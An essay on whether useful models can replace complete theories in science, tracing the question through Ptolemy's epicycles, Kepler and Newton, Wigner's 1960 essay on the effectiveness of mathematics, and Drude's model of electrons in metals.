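# Can useful models replace complete theories in science? The question from Wigner to Box and machine learning

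## Models, theories and laws: the example of the planets, from Ptolemy to Einstein

A scientific model is a simplified representation of some part of the world, in equations, words or a computer program, that people use to reason about it. Weather forecasters, economists and epidemiologists use models that they generally know are false in some respects. Weather models, for example, divide the atmosphere into grid boxes, and some epidemic models assume that a population mixes evenly. A theory is a set of general laws and concepts from which scientists can derive the behaviour of many different systems. Newton's theory of gravity covers falling apples, moons, comets and tides, while a formula for the tides in one harbour is a model of that harbour. A law is a general statement, usually an equation, that holds for every case of some kind.

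Models known to be false often work very well, and people have long argued over whether a useful model can replace a complete theory. A complete theory accounts for everything in a stated domain from its own laws, without separate fitting for each new case. No actual theory fully meets this standard. The physicist Eugene Wigner, who compared Newton with Ptolemy in a 1960 essay on mathematics and physics, changed the direction of the argument, as did the statistician George Box and, more recently, the builders of large neural networks.

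Whether a model can replace a theory depends largely on what the theory is needed for. Theories have at least four jobs. The first is forecasting familiar cases, such as where Mars will be next spring, given centuries of records of Mars. The second, which is harder, is forecasting new kinds of cases, such as the path of a comet nobody has seen before. The third is predicting the effect of an intervention, a change that somebody makes or imagines, such as firing a spacecraft's engine or doubling the mass of the Sun. The fourth is explaining why things happen, such as why the planets move as they do. Planetary astronomy shows that success at one job doesn't guarantee success at the others, because for some 1,400 years astronomers forecast familiar cases quite well with a physically wrong picture of the heavens.

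### Ptolemy's circles

Against the background of the stars Mars usually drifts eastward. Every two years or so it slows, stops, runs backwards for a couple of months and then resumes its course. Ptolemy, who worked in Alexandria in the second century AD, reproduced this by putting each planet on a small circle, the epicycle, whose centre travels round a larger circle, the deferent, with the Earth near the middle. When the planet swings through the near side of its epicycle, it appears from the Earth to go backwards. (For Mars, Jupiter and Saturn the epicycle in effect reproduces the Earth's own yearly trip round the Sun.)

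The planets also change speed in a way that these simple epicycles do not capture. Ptolemy therefore added the equant, a point on the opposite side of the deferent's centre from the Earth. The centre of the epicycle moves at a constant angular rate as seen from the equant, so its speed along the deferent varies.

Lyra (2020), in *A Historical Method Approach to Teaching Kepler's 2nd law*, compared the actual positions of Mars with three circular models of its orbit, using the Sun as the central body. A circle centred on the Sun, with steady motion, gives errors of up to 30 degrees in the sky. Shifting the centre of the circle away from the Sun cuts this to 15 degrees. Adding Ptolemy's equant cuts it to half a degree, which is less than the error of about one degree in his own observations. Aristarchus's Sun-centred scheme was closer to the truth, but according to *A primer on Fourier Series*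 (2025), Earth-centred calculations agreed far better with ancient measurements.

The sizes of the circles, their rates of turning and the position of the equant are parameters, which are numbers a modeller sets by fitting the model to data. A model's domain of validity is the range of conditions in which its error stays within a stated tolerance. Here the condition that matters is the orbit's eccentricity, e, which measures how far the orbit departs from a centred circle (zero for a circle, close to one for a long thin ellipse). For Mercury, with e of about 0.2, Lyra found the equant model accurate to 40 arcminutes (an arcminute is a sixtieth of a degree). For an imaginary planet with e = 0.45, the model's error is more than 10 degrees.

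The algebra shows why Ptolemy's model worked. Let M be an angle that grows in proportion to time, E the planet's angle as seen from the centre of its orbit, and e the orbit's eccentricity. Ptolemy's equant gives E = M + arcsin(e sin M), while the rule Johannes Kepler found in the seventeenth century is E = M + e sin E. When e is small, both reduce to E ≈ M + e sin M and differ only in terms of order e². *Optimizing the Ptolemaic Model of Planetary and Solar Motion* (Rushkin, 2015) makes the same point about the whole system, which captures eccentricity only to first order and would be exact if the true orbits were circles. Ptolemy's astronomy worked because the planets he could see happen to have nearly circular orbits, which he could not have learned from the astronomy itself.

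### Why circles can fit anything

There is a further reason to be careful about what a good fit shows. Let a complex number z = x + iy stand for a point in the plane. A point moving steadily round a circle has the position c·exp(iωt), where ω is its rate of turning and c is a complex number that fixes the radius and the starting angle. Mounting one circle on another just means adding their positions, so a planet that rides on a whole stack of circles has the position

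z(t) = Σ c_k exp(iω_k t).

This is a Fourier series, the standard modern way of breaking a complicated motion into simple oscillations. In *Quasi periodic motions from Hipparchus to Kolmogorov*, the physicist Gallavotti treats the two descriptions as completely equivalent and describes Greek astronomy as a search for Fourier coefficients by geometrical means.

In 1960 the philosopher of science Hanson, in *The Mathematical Power of Epicyclical Astronomy*, spelled out the consequence. Take any closed path f(t) that is continuous, has finite length and repeats with period P. Let the circles turn at whole-number multiples of 2π/P, some forwards and some backwards, and choose the coefficients by

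c_k = (1/P) ∫ f(t) exp(−2πikt/P) dt,

with the integral running over one period. Then for any error you care to name, however small, some finite number of circles keeps the planet within that error of the path at every moment. Hanson's showpiece was a planet with a square orbit. For a square traced at steady speed the recipe is short: a main circle of radius 1, an epicycle of radius 1/9 turning backwards three times as fast, one of radius 1/25 turning forwards five times as fast, one of 1/49 turning backwards seven times as fast, and so on. Four circles stay within about 5 per cent of the distance from the centre to a corner. About twenty stay within 1 per cent.

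Hanson meant this as a defence of Ptolemy, whose mathematics historians had belittled. But a scheme that can draw squares as easily as ellipses would have fitted the planets however they moved, so its success is very little evidence about what moves them. This objection applies to the general scheme, which allows any number of circles. Ptolemy's own version had only a few parameters per planet, so it could fail to fit the observations. The popular story that medieval astronomers kept adding epicycles to rescue it seems to be a myth, since historians who went through the tables found no trace of the additions.

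Extra circles can also spoil forecasts. Suppose an astronomer has thirty measured positions of a planet, each slightly wrong. A path built from thirty circles with suitable rates will pass through all thirty points exactly, errors included, but it may be badly wrong between and beyond them. This is called overfitting, which means matching the accidental features of the data so closely that forecasts of new data get worse.

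A model may also match the quantity it was adjusted to fit and get a related quantity wrong. Gallavotti's example is Ptolemy's model of the Moon. Ptolemy adjusted its circles until they gave the Moon's direction in the sky correctly, but the same circles imply large changes in the Moon's distance, and so in its apparent size, that nobody has ever seen. This bothered Copernicus, and nobody knows why it apparently did not bother Ptolemy.

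### Kepler's laws and Newton's theory

Tycho Brahe, a Danish astronomer of the late sixteenth century, measured planetary positions to about 2 arcminutes. Against data of that quality an error of 30 arcminutes is hopeless. Kepler, who inherited the data, took four observations of Mars at times when the Sun, the Earth and Mars stood in line, and he searched for the point from which Mars would appear to turn at a steady rate. As Lyra recounts, his best attempt still missed by 8 arcminutes, and he gave up the equant. The three rules he eventually published, in 1609 and 1619, are these:

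1. Each planet moves in an ellipse, with the Sun at one focus.
2. The line from the Sun to the planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times.
3. The square of a planet's period T is proportional to the cube of its mean distance a from the Sun: T² = k·a³, with the same k for every planet.

Better data alone probably did not force Kepler to adopt the ellipse. *Epicycles, eccentrics, and ellipses* (1985) concludes that circular models with one or two extra epicycles could have matched the accuracy of Tycho's observations, and that the mathematics was within reach at the time. Astronomers did not settle on Kepler's rules at once, either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Newton's Philosophiae Naturalis Principia Mathematica*, by 1680 Newton knew of seven ways to calculate planetary orbits, including Kepler's, all of roughly equal accuracy. All seven used an ellipse,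 though the ellipse of Mars is only 0.4 per cent narrower than it is long, but most replaced Kepler's equal-areas rule with some other construction. Judged only by their fit to the observations, Kepler's "laws" were one of several good methods of calculation.

Isaac Newton's *Principia* of 1687 changed their standing. The simplest case, a planet of mass m on a circular orbit of radius a round a Sun of mass M, takes a few lines. Newton's law of gravity gives the Sun's pull as GMm/a², where G is a constant of nature. A body going round a circle at speed v accelerates towards the centre at v²/a, and by Newton's second law the force equals mass times acceleration:

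GMm/a² = m·v²/a.

The planet covers the circumference 2πa in one period, so v = 2πa/T. Putting this in and cancelling m leaves

T² = 4π²a³/(GM).

This is Kepler's third law, with something extra. Kepler's constant k was a number read off from the planets. Newton's equation shows what it is made of: 4π² divided by G times the mass of the Sun. It is the same for all planets because they all circle the same Sun, and the planet's own mass drops out. (Historically Newton argued the other way, from the third law and the mathematics of circular motion to a force that falls with the square of the distance.)

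This equation can be used to calculate masses, which no fit to the planets could supply. The Earth's distance from the Sun, 1.496 × 10¹¹ metres, its period, 3.156 × 10⁷ seconds, and the laboratory value of G give the Sun's mass as about 2.0 × 10³⁰ kilograms. The orbit of one of Jupiter's moons gives the mass of Jupiter in the same way. Newton did not have a value for G, but he could use this method to compare the masses of the Sun, Jupiter, Saturn and the Earth. He could not use it for our Moon, because nothing orbited it.

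Comets were a new kind of case because their orbits are very long and thin, often steeply tilted, and sometimes run in the opposite direction to those of the planets. Newton treated them as bodies under the same pull from the Sun. For the comet of 1723, the calculated and observed positions agreed to within one arcminute. Treating comets and planets alike also did much to discredit the rival idea that a swirling fluid carries the planets around.

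The planets must also pull on one another, so Kepler's laws are not strictly true, as Newton knew. Treating a planet as attracted only by the Sun is an idealization, an assumption made on purpose though known to be false. The philosopher Smith, in *Closing the Loop*, argues that this idealization is special because, according to the theory, it would hold exactly if there were no other bodies or forces. Any systematic departure from it must then come from something in the world that the calculation left out. A departure from a fitted curve may instead mean only that the wrong type of curve was chosen. Smith's leading example is a slow swing in the motions of Jupiter and Saturn, which Pierre-Simon Laplace traced in 1785 to the pull between them. Each cycle takes nearly 900 years and shifts Saturn by up to 60 arcminutes, twice the apparent width of the Moon.

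The schemes differ most sharply in whether they can predict the effects of an intervention. Newton's equation predicts that if the Sun had twice its mass and the Earth kept its distance, a year would last 365 days divided by the square root of 2, or about 258 days. Kepler's rules cannot predict this because they do not relate k to the Sun's mass, and a model built from epicycles cannot represent the change at all. As Gallavotti observes, Greek astronomers worked only from the motions they saw, so they could not study a solar system with differently sized orbits, as astronomers have done routinely since Newton.

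Newton's theory even explains why models built from circles worked. To first order in the eccentricity e, a Keplerian orbit with semi-major axis a is a circle whose centre lies 3ea/2 from the Sun, plus a single epicycle of radius ea/2 turning twice as fast. For Mars, the epicycle's radius is under 5 per cent of the main circle's. *Copernicus's epicycles from Newton's gravitational force law via linear perturbation theory* (2008) derives epicycles of this kind from the force law, so the old model corresponds to the first terms of a series that gravity determines.

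### Neptune and Mercury

William Herschel discovered Uranus in 1781. Over the following decades it strayed from its calculated path, and by the mid-1840s the discrepancy had reached 120 arcseconds (two arcminutes), even after astronomers had allowed for the pulls of Jupiter and Saturn. Rather than add a small correcting term for Uranus, Urbain Le Verrier in France and John Couch Adams in England, working separately, assumed that Newton's law was right and that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus, and they calculated where it had to be. Observers in Berlin found Neptune on 23 September 1846 (APS News, *September 23, 1846*, 2020). Smith stresses that Neptune is not only visible through a telescope but also causes small disturbances in Saturn's motion that nobody had noticed before. Such confirmation is a much stronger kind of success than agreement with the data one started from.

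The same strategy then failed on Mercury. The long axis of Mercury's orbit turns slowly, and the pull of the other planets accounts for all but about 43 arcseconds of this turning per century. At that rate, the unexplained part would take more than 4,000 years to add up to the apparent width of the Moon. In 1859 Le Verrier proposed that there was unseen matter inside Mercury's orbit, and astronomers spent years looking there for a planet they called Vulcan, which does not exist.

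In November 1915 Albert Einstein derived the missing amount from general relativity, his new theory, in which gravity is a curvature of space and time. For each trip round the Sun, the theory adds to the turning of the orbit an angle of

6πGM / (c²a(1 − e²)),

where c is the speed of light. For Mercury this comes to about a tenth of an arcsecond per orbit, and with some 415 orbits in a century the total is 43 arcseconds. The formula has no parameter to adjust: astronomers and physicists had measured every quantity in it for other purposes. An extra epicycle could have matched the 43 arcseconds as well, of course, but its maker would have had to put the number in by hand.

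Einstein's theory of gravity superseded Newton's, but almost nobody stopped using Newton's. Newton's theory is a limiting case of Einstein's, reached when speeds are low and gravity is weak, and for most orbits the difference is tiny. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network on planetary orbits they had simulated with Newton's laws. From the standpoint of general relativity, Newton's theory is now a very good model, and we know well where it is valid.

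### Two attitudes to success

Instrumentalism is the view that theories are tools for calculation, which can be better or worse at their task but are not true or false descriptions of what lies behind the observations. Realism is the view that a successful theory is at least roughly true, including its claims about things nobody can see directly.

Both the realist and the instrumentalist attitudes are old. When Copernicus published his Sun-centred astronomy in 1543, the theologian Andreas Osiander, who saw the book through the press, slipped in an unsigned preface saying that an astronomer's hypotheses need not be true or even probable, so long as the calculations match the observations. Ptolemy can be read either way. He showed that two different arrangements of circles give identical motions and, as Hanson notes, called the hypotheses interchangeable, which sounds instrumentalist. But in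 a passage quoted by the Victorian historian Whewell, he also pleaded that complexity in the heavens should surprise no one, which he would hardly have needed to do if his circles were only a calculating device. Kepler was fairly clearly a realist. He exposed Osiander as the writer of the preface, and, as Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?*, he presented his own work as "celestial physics" and refused to have it taken as a device for fitting Tycho's data.

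Pierre Duhem, a French physicist and historian of the early twentieth century, made the most careful case for something close to instrumentalism. He argued that every physical law is approximate, so strictly speaking it is neither true nor false, and any other law that represents the same experiments equally well is equally acceptable. The seven ways of calculating orbits in 1680 fit his description. Einstein's theory seems to settle the matter in his favor, because for two centuries the evidence for Newton's theory was equally good evidence for a rival that nobody had thought of.

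Smith thinks this misreads the evidence. Astronomers after Newton mostly asked what caused each mismatch between prediction and observation, rather than whether predictions matched, and they repeatedly found a physical source that then showed up elsewhere. Those findings, such as the existence of Neptune and Jupiter's disturbance of Saturn, survived the move to general relativity in 1915. The details that make a difference to the orbits are the same in Einstein's theory as in Newton's. General relativity does, however, drop the force of gravity.

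This seems the better reading, though it supports only a limited realism about planets, their masses and which of them disturbs which, and much less about the ultimate nature of gravity. Newton left room for this limit. He declined to offer a mechanism, meaning the parts and interactions that would produce the attraction, and held that the law could stand without one. The Dutch physicist Christiaan Huygens admired the *Principia* but thought attraction at a distance absurd. It was therefore an open question how much the best theory of the age explained, since its central force had no known cause.

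### What "replace" can mean

The planets supply examples of several different things that people might mean when they talk of a model replacing a theory.

Very few people object to using a model for routine calculations in place of a theory they still accept. Physicists use Newton's gravity instead of Einstein's in this way, and they can use general relativity to work out when Newton's is accurate enough.

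A model can also be used where no theory exists. Ptolemy had no physics of the heavens from which to derive his circles, so he fitted them to observations. The only reason to trust such a model is its record of matching observations, and that record doesn't show where the model stops being valid. For example, the fit of an equant to Mars doesn't show that it would fail for a comet.

Einstein's theory displaced Newton's as the best account of gravity, but this replaced one theory with another that covered more cases, so it is a poor precedent for doing without theories.

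The strongest claim is that a good enough model removes the need to look for a theory. This is true only if the model does all four jobs, or if nobody needs the ones it cannot do. An astronomer in 1500 who wanted the position of Mars to within a degree or two could have made a decent case that nobody needed the remaining jobs.

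## Wigner's 1960 essay: why mathematics works in physics, and why success does not prove truth

Ptolemy's circles and Newton's law of gravity both predicted the motions of the planets well, and neither turned out to be strictly true. Eugene Wigner, a Princeton physicist who won a Nobel Prize in 1963 for his work on symmetry in atomic and nuclear physics, used both as examples in a lecture at New York University in May 1959. The published text, *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Mathematics in the Natural Sciences* (1960), became famous for its title and its claim that mathematics describes nature far more accurately than anyone had reason to expect. Wigner also argued that because nobody knows why mathematics works so well, a theory's accuracy does not prove that it is true, or that no quite different theory would do as well.

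Wigner compared the physicist to a man with a bunch of keys who opens door after door with the first or second key he tries. The man begins to doubt that each door has only one key.

Commentators have written mostly about the unreasonable effectiveness of mathematics and much less about Wigner's doubt that success proves truth. Islami (2016), in *A match not made in heaven*, argues that they were so busy explaining away the "miracle" that they overlooked what he wrote about the limits of physical laws. The occasion may have encouraged the talk of miracles, since this was the first lecture in a series honouring the mathematician Richard Courant, who delighted in the playful and inventive side of mathematics.

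### Invented concepts and conditional laws

Counting and elementary geometry grew out of experience, so it is no surprise that they apply to the world. But according to Wigner, mathematicians invent more advanced concepts because they lend themselves to clever manipulation and lead to beautiful, general results. His main example is the complex numbers, since nothing that people see or touch suggests them. For a planet moving in a circle, they are only a convenience, because an astronomer could handle the x and y coordinates separately. In quantum mechanics, the theory of atoms and their parts, physicists describe the state of a system by a vector (in effect a list of numbers, often infinitely long) whose entries are complex. Wigner thought complex numbers were close to a necessity there.

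Wigner's account of physics begins with Galileo's discovery that two rocks dropped together from the same height land together. This is true anywhere on Earth, in any century, whether or not it is raining and no matter who drops the rocks. Wigner called this kind of independence "invariance" and thought physics would be impossible without it, because nobody could find a law if the result depended on the date, the place and everything else at once. Finding the few conditions that do matter takes skill. Galileo, for example, kept to fairly heavy bodies, which air resistance hardly affects.

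The resulting laws are conditional statements of what will follow if things are a certain way now. Newton's mechanics gives the acceleration of every body from the bodies' positions and velocities, but it does not imply that the Earth exists or that the Moon's orbit should be nearly circular. Physicists call such facts initial conditions, and nobody expects to find accurate regularities in them. Physicists can therefore forecast only when they know all the conditions that matter, which is rare in nature, so their most spectacular predictions concern machines such as radar sets and nuclear reactors, where they have arranged the conditions themselves. Even a complete theory of some domain would need many facts from outside its own laws.

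Wigner considered two easy explanations of why the laws of physics are mathematical. Both could explain why physicists believe the theories they do, but not why the formulas they choose are accurate far beyond the data that suggested them. The first is that physicists may be rather irresponsible, and when they find a connection that looks like a familiar formula, they conclude too quickly that it is that formula. The second is that physicists may accept only beautiful theories, as Einstein suggested, and mathematicians happen to collect beautiful concepts.

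### Gravity, helium and the Lamb shift

Newton supported his law of gravity by comparing a falling stone with the Moon. The Moon is about 60 Earth radii from the Earth's centre, so if gravity weakens with the square of the distance, the Moon should accelerate towards us at 1/3600 of the stone's 9.81 metres per second squared, or about 0.0027. In modern units, the Moon's orbit has a radius a of 3.84 × 10⁸ metres and a period T of 27.3 days, and the formula 4π²a/T² gives the same figure. Wigner described this as a single and, in Newton's day, very approximate coincidence. He said Newton could check the law to within about 4 per cent. By 1959 physicists knew it was accurate to better than a ten-thousandth of a per cent, at least 40,000 times more precise.

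Newton's law of gravitation, Wigner's first example, was already known to be false when he wrote, despite its accuracy. Mercury travels about 540 million arcseconds in a century, so the 43 that Newton's theory fails to explain are a discrepancy of about 0.000008 per cent, well within Wigner's figure.

The law also has a narrow scope when taken literally. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Applicability of Mathematics in Physics*, the formula for the pull between two bodies is exact only for perfect, uncharged spheres with nothing else nearby.

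Wigner's second case is quantum mechanics. In 1925 Werner Heisenberg found rules for calculating the properties of simple atomic systems, and Max Born recognised them as the rules for multiplying matrices, grids of numbers that mathematicians had studied long before. With matrices the order of multiplication can change the answer. Born, Heisenberg and Pascual Jordan replaced the position q and momentum p of classical mechanics by matrices obeying

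qp − pq = iħ,

where i is the square root of −1 and ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. Wolfgang Pauli soon showed that the scheme gives the right energies for hydrogen. Wigner found this satisfactory but unsurprising, because Heisenberg had distilled his rules partly from the older theory of hydrogen.

Helium was a real test. It has two electrons, which repel each other, and their classical equations of motion lack the regular, repeating solutions that Heisenberg's original rules assumed. Those rules are meaningless for helium. The matrix equation is not. The energy is

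H = (p₁² + p₂²)/2m − 2e²/r₁ − 2e²/r₂ + e²/r₁₂,

where m and e are the mass and charge of an electron, r₁ and r₂ are the electrons' distances from the nucleus and r₁₂ is the distance between them. Compared with hydrogen there is a second electron, a doubled nuclear charge and a last term for the ordinary electrical repulsion. There is no new parameter to fit. In 1959 Toichiro Kinoshita at Cornell and Norman Bazley at the US Bureau of Standards calculated the lowest energy, and the result agreed with experiment to one part in ten million, the accuracy of the measurements. Here, Wigner wrote, physicists had surely "got something out" of the equations that they did not put in. Jordan told him that a disagreement over helium and the heavier atoms would have been the last chance to alter the theory's framework.

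Helium is still a severe test. According to *Metrology in a two-electron atom* (2025), measurements involving the lowest state are not precise enough to test current calculations, so physicists use a long-lived excited state instead. For the energy needed to remove an electron from that state, Drake and Bondy (2026), in *Theory for the Rydberg states of helium*, found that measurement and theory differ by 0.474 megahertz out of about 1.15 billion (physicists often state energies as frequencies). The difference is only four parts in ten billion, but it is nine times the estimated uncertainty. It could come from an omitted term in a very long calculation or from something missing in the theory. Either way, the agreement is imperfect, though far closer than the one that impressed Wigner.

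The Lamb shift is a tiny difference between two energy levels of hydrogen that earlier equations had made exactly equal. Willis Lamb and Robert Retherford measured it in 1947. Quantum electrodynamics, the quantum theory of light and charged particles, accounts for it, and Wigner said the two agreed to better than one part in a thousand. He called the theory purely mathematical and said experiment had contributed only by showing that there was an effect to measure. *Sub-part-per-trillion test of the Standard Model with atomic hydrogen* (2026) has since tested corrections of this kind to 0.5 parts per million, roughly two thousand times more closely.

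"Purely mathematical" is a little too strong, because physicists still have to measure the charge and mass of the electron. *The Proton Radius Puzzle* (2026) describes how two measured inputs limit the tests in hydrogen. One of them is the size of the proton, for which experiments gave conflicting values for years. But these few constants are the same in every calculation, whereas an astronomer using epicycles needs a new set of circles for each planet.

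### The empirical law of epistemology

Wigner called the pattern in these cases the "empirical law of epistemology" (epistemology is the theory of knowledge). Under this law, physicists can state the laws of nature in concepts chosen for their manipulability, and laws stated this way are extremely accurate within a strictly limited scope. The philosopher Mark Steiner, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, summarized Wigner's reasoning as follows. Mathematical concepts come from people's sense of beauty, and it is unreasonable to expect such concepts to be much use in physics. Many of them are useful there, so their effectiveness is unreasonable.

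Wigner called the pattern "empirical" because he thought people had discovered it by studying the world and could not have deduced it in advance. He pointed out that there is a simple general formula for the accelerations of the planets but none for their positions or velocities, and that nobody could have known beforehand that the simplicity would appear in the accelerations. He also thought physicists needed the pattern emotionally, because they would hardly search for laws without some assurance that laws could be found. A colleague called the pattern an article of faith.

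The success of mathematics in physics may, like any empirical law, have limits that nobody has yet reached. *Anomalies in Physical Cosmology* (2022) gives a reason to take this possibility seriously. Living things could hardly have evolved if matter on the everyday scale behaved erratically, so creatures able to study nature are bound to find regularity at that scale. Erratic behaviour at much deeper levels need not have harmed them, so their evolution is no assurance that it is absent. Wigner listed a few successes as evidence but did not count failures, and later critics attacked this omission.

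### Are our theories the only ones possible?

A student at Princeton once asked Wigner how physicists could know that their theories were the right ones when they test them on a rather narrow choice of phenomena. If they had studied the phenomena they now ignore and ignored some they now study, could they have built a theory that explained just as much but had almost nothing in common with the present one? Wigner admitted that he had no definite evidence against this.

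*A naturalist account of the limited, and hence reasonable, effectiveness of mathematics* (2015) argues that most mathematical laws in physics are not the only ones that would fit the phenomena they describe, and that physicists prefer the simplest version because it is a convenient tool, but in time discover that it is wrong.

Wigner worried more about conflict between theories. Physicists hope that their laws will eventually merge into one consistent picture. But he wrote that some laws might never have anything to do with one another, or that two theories might contradict each other while each is so convincing in its own domain that nobody will give it up.

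Wigner took quantum theory and relativity as his example. Relativity starts from definite events, such as two particles meeting at a point in space and time, and uses a curved four-dimensional space. In quantum theory such a meeting is not sharply located, and the mathematics uses a space of infinitely many dimensions. Wigner knew of no theory to which both were approximations. He said all physicists believed that one existed, but that it was possible to imagine that none could be found. Quantum electrodynamics combines quantum theory with special relativity, which leaves out gravity, but no experiment has yet confirmed a theory that combines quantum theory with general relativity.

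To judge how likely a lasting conflict between theories is, Wigner imagined physicists who know somewhat less than we do. They would have theories that we now regard as false, with numerical agreement impressive enough to count as proof. With enough such theories, they would eventually run into contradictions. We may be in the same position relative to some wider theory that we are unable to discover. If so, we should expect our own theories to conflict as they multiply, a prospect Wigner called "the nightmare of the theorist".

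The argument depends on the assumption that a modest gain in knowledge is unlikely to make an inconsistent picture consistent, and Wigner admitted in a footnote that he had written the passage with great hesitation. The history of physics gives some reason to doubt this assumption. In 1913 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr proposed that the electron in a hydrogen atom travels only on certain orbits, although the accepted theory of electricity implied that it should radiate its energy away and fall into the nucleus. The two theories were both successful but contradicted each other, and quantum mechanics removed the contradiction within about fifteen years.

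Wigner's other example of a possible conflict, between physics and the laws of heredity, has held up less well than his example of quantum theory and relativity. He believed that something close to a contradiction already existed, but biologists have since traced heredity in great detail to the chemistry of DNA, and no such contradiction has appeared.

### False theories that work

Wigner based his fear on three false theories that give what he called "alarmingly accurate" results: Bohr's atom, Ptolemy's epicycles and the free-electron theory of metals. He thought the first two were fairly easy to dismiss, because their successes were narrow and later theories account for everything they got right.

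Bohr's success was narrow but exact. His formula for the frequency of light that hydrogen emits when the electron drops from orbit n₁ to orbit n₂ is

ν = R(1/n₂² − 1/n₁²), with R = 3.29 × 10¹⁵ per second.

For a drop from the third orbit to the second, Bohr's model gives a frequency of 4.57 × 10¹⁴ per second, which matches the red light that hydrogen emits, although modern physics has no such orbits. In 1916 Arnold Sommerfeld extended the model to include elliptical orbits and special relativity, and derived the correct formula for the fine splitting of hydrogen's lines. Paul Dirac obtained the same formula from relativistic quantum mechanics in 1928. Sommerfeld had left out the electron's spin, which is essential to the modern explanation, and its wave nature, but for hydrogen the errors from these two omissions cancel. Pizzochero (2025), in *Two Wrongs Make One Right*, reports that many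 physicists regard this as an accident, while the philosopher Peter Vickers argues that Sommerfeld's theory shared enough mathematical structure with Dirac's to explain its success.

The free-electron theory irritated Wigner because it described many properties of solids very well, yet physicists were convinced that it was only a crude approximation. The simplest version of the theory shows how a false model can give correct results.

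### Electrons in metals

Good conductors of electricity usually conduct heat well too. In 1853 Gustav Wiedemann and Rudolph Franz found that the ratio of the two conductivities is about the same for many metals at a given temperature, and Ludvig Lorenz later showed that it rises in proportion to the temperature. Dividing the ratio by the temperature gives about the same number for many metals, which physicists call the Lorenz number. At 273 kelvin (0 °C) it ranges from 2.12 × 10⁻⁸ W Ω/K² for sodium to 2.90 × 10⁻⁸ W Ω/K² for niobium.

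In 1900, three years after the discovery of the electron, Paul Drude treated the electrons in a metal as a gas of tiny classical particles. They fly about freely, bounce off fixed ions and otherwise exert no forces on anything. Let n be the number of electrons per unit volume, τ the average time between collisions, v² the average squared speed and c the heat capacity of the electrons per unit volume, meaning the energy needed to warm them by one degree. The electrical conductivity σ and the thermal conductivity κ are then

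σ = ne²τ/m and κ = v²τc/3.

For a classical gas, mv²/2 = 3kT/2 and c = 3nk/2, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. Substituting these gives

κ/(σT) = (3/2)(k/e)² = 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ W Ω/K².

The number of electrons, their mass and the time between collisions all cancel, which explains why the ratio should be the same for different metals. Nobody before Drude could explain this. However, the predicted value is about half the measured one.

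Drude himself published a value of 2.2 × 10⁻⁸, very close to the typical measured value of 2.4 × 10⁻⁸, but an error had doubled his result. *Drude's lesser known error of a factor of two and Lorentz's correction* (Singh, 2024) explains that he used different times for electrical conductivity and for heat. For electrical conductivity, he used the average time an electron has been accelerating at any instant, which is half of what he took to be the time between collisions. For heat, he put the full time into an existing formula from the theory of gases. Hendrik Lorentz corrected the error in 1905 by using one relaxation time for both, but it survived in textbooks, including one that Singh wrote.

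Even the corrected value is much closer to the truth than the model deserves. Electrons obey a quantum rule, the Pauli exclusion principle, that allows at most two of them in each energy level. They fill the levels from the bottom up, and the highest filled level, the Fermi energy ε, is typically a few electronvolts. The thermal energy kT at room temperature is only about 0.026 electronvolts. Electrons deep in the stack can't absorb this small amount because the levels just above them are full, so only the few near the top contribute to the heat capacity. Those few move very fast. When Sommerfeld worked this out in 1928, he found

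v² = 2ε/m and c = (π²/2)(kT/ε)nk.

For a metal with a Fermi energy of 5 electronvolts at room temperature, Drude's heat capacity is about 60 times too large and his squared speed about 130 times too small. The Lorenz number depends on the product of the two. The Fermi energy cancels from it, leaving

κ/(σT) = (π²/3)(k/e)² = 2.44 × 10⁻⁸ W Ω/K².

Pizzochero asks what would have happened if someone had corrected only one of Drude's errors. The answers below are for the same 5-electronvolt metal.

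| Calculation | Lorenz number (W Ω/K²) |
|---|---|
| Drude, as published | 2.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Drude, with the factor of two corrected | 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Quantum speed, classical heat capacity | 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Classical speed, quantum heat capacity | 1.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Sommerfeld, with both quantum values | 2.44 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Measured in various metals at 273 K | 2.12 to 2.90 × 10⁻⁸ |

Making the model truer in one respect makes its prediction about a hundred times worse and no longer proportional to temperature. The same problem can arise whenever someone improves a working model one assumption at a time. Pizzochero gives a current example from computer calculations of metal surfaces. An older approximation often predicts surface energies better than a newer one that is closer to the exact theory, because the older one's two large errors have opposite signs and partly cancel.

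Pizzochero concludes that coincidence can be a perfectly good explanation of a theory's success. This goes against a standard argument for realism, that the success of science would be an incredible coincidence if its theories were not at least roughly true. The conclusion seems right for the size of Drude's number, but less right for its constancy. Drude correctly supposed that the same electrons carry both charge and heat and that collisions hinder both in the same way. That is why n, m and τ drop out of his calculation, and they drop out of Sommerfeld's for the same reason. So the model was partly true, and the true part explained why the ratio is nearly universal. (Where the supposition about collisions fails, as it does in many metals at intermediate low temperatures, the Wiedemann–Franz law fails too.)

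Other measurements could expose the fluke. With one free electron per atom, Drude's model implies that a metal should need about 50% more heat to warm by one degree than an insulating solid with the same number of atoms. Experiments showed no such excess. Ptolemy's model similarly got the Moon's direction right but its distance wrong.

Neither Drude's model nor Sommerfeld's explains why some solids are insulators, because both assume that electrons move freely, which they don't in an insulator. Yet Wigner credited the "free-electron theory" with explaining why an insulator's resistance can be 10²⁶ times that of a metal. He seems to have meant the later band theory, which includes the regularly spaced ions that both earlier models ignore. The ions' electrical pull splits the electrons' possible energies into bands separated by gaps. Electrons that completely fill a band cannot carry a current,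 because every state they might shift into is taken. If the next band is empty and the gap is wide, the solid insulates. Band theory still treats each electron as independent of the others, although they repel each other strongly, and in 1959 physicists could not properly explain from the full theory why that worked.

### Models in place of theories

Drude's model of metals gives some support to the idea that science can do without theories. Lecturers still teach it, and Toffoli (2026), in *The Drude theory of metals*, recommends it for rough estimates while noting that some of its successes come from cancelling errors. It is enough to estimate a metal's thermal conductivity from its electrical conductivity to within a factor of two or so.

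Physicists know that Drude's success was partly luck because they can compare his model with Sommerfeld's theory. Wigner made this point about false theories in general, which people call false because they conflict with a more comprehensive picture. As with Ptolemy's circles, the model's good record alone would not show which of its other predictions to trust. Drude's electrons slow down as the metal cools, while Sommerfeld's hardly do. Both theories give the right ratio at every temperature where the law holds, so more measurements of that ratio would never show which is correct.

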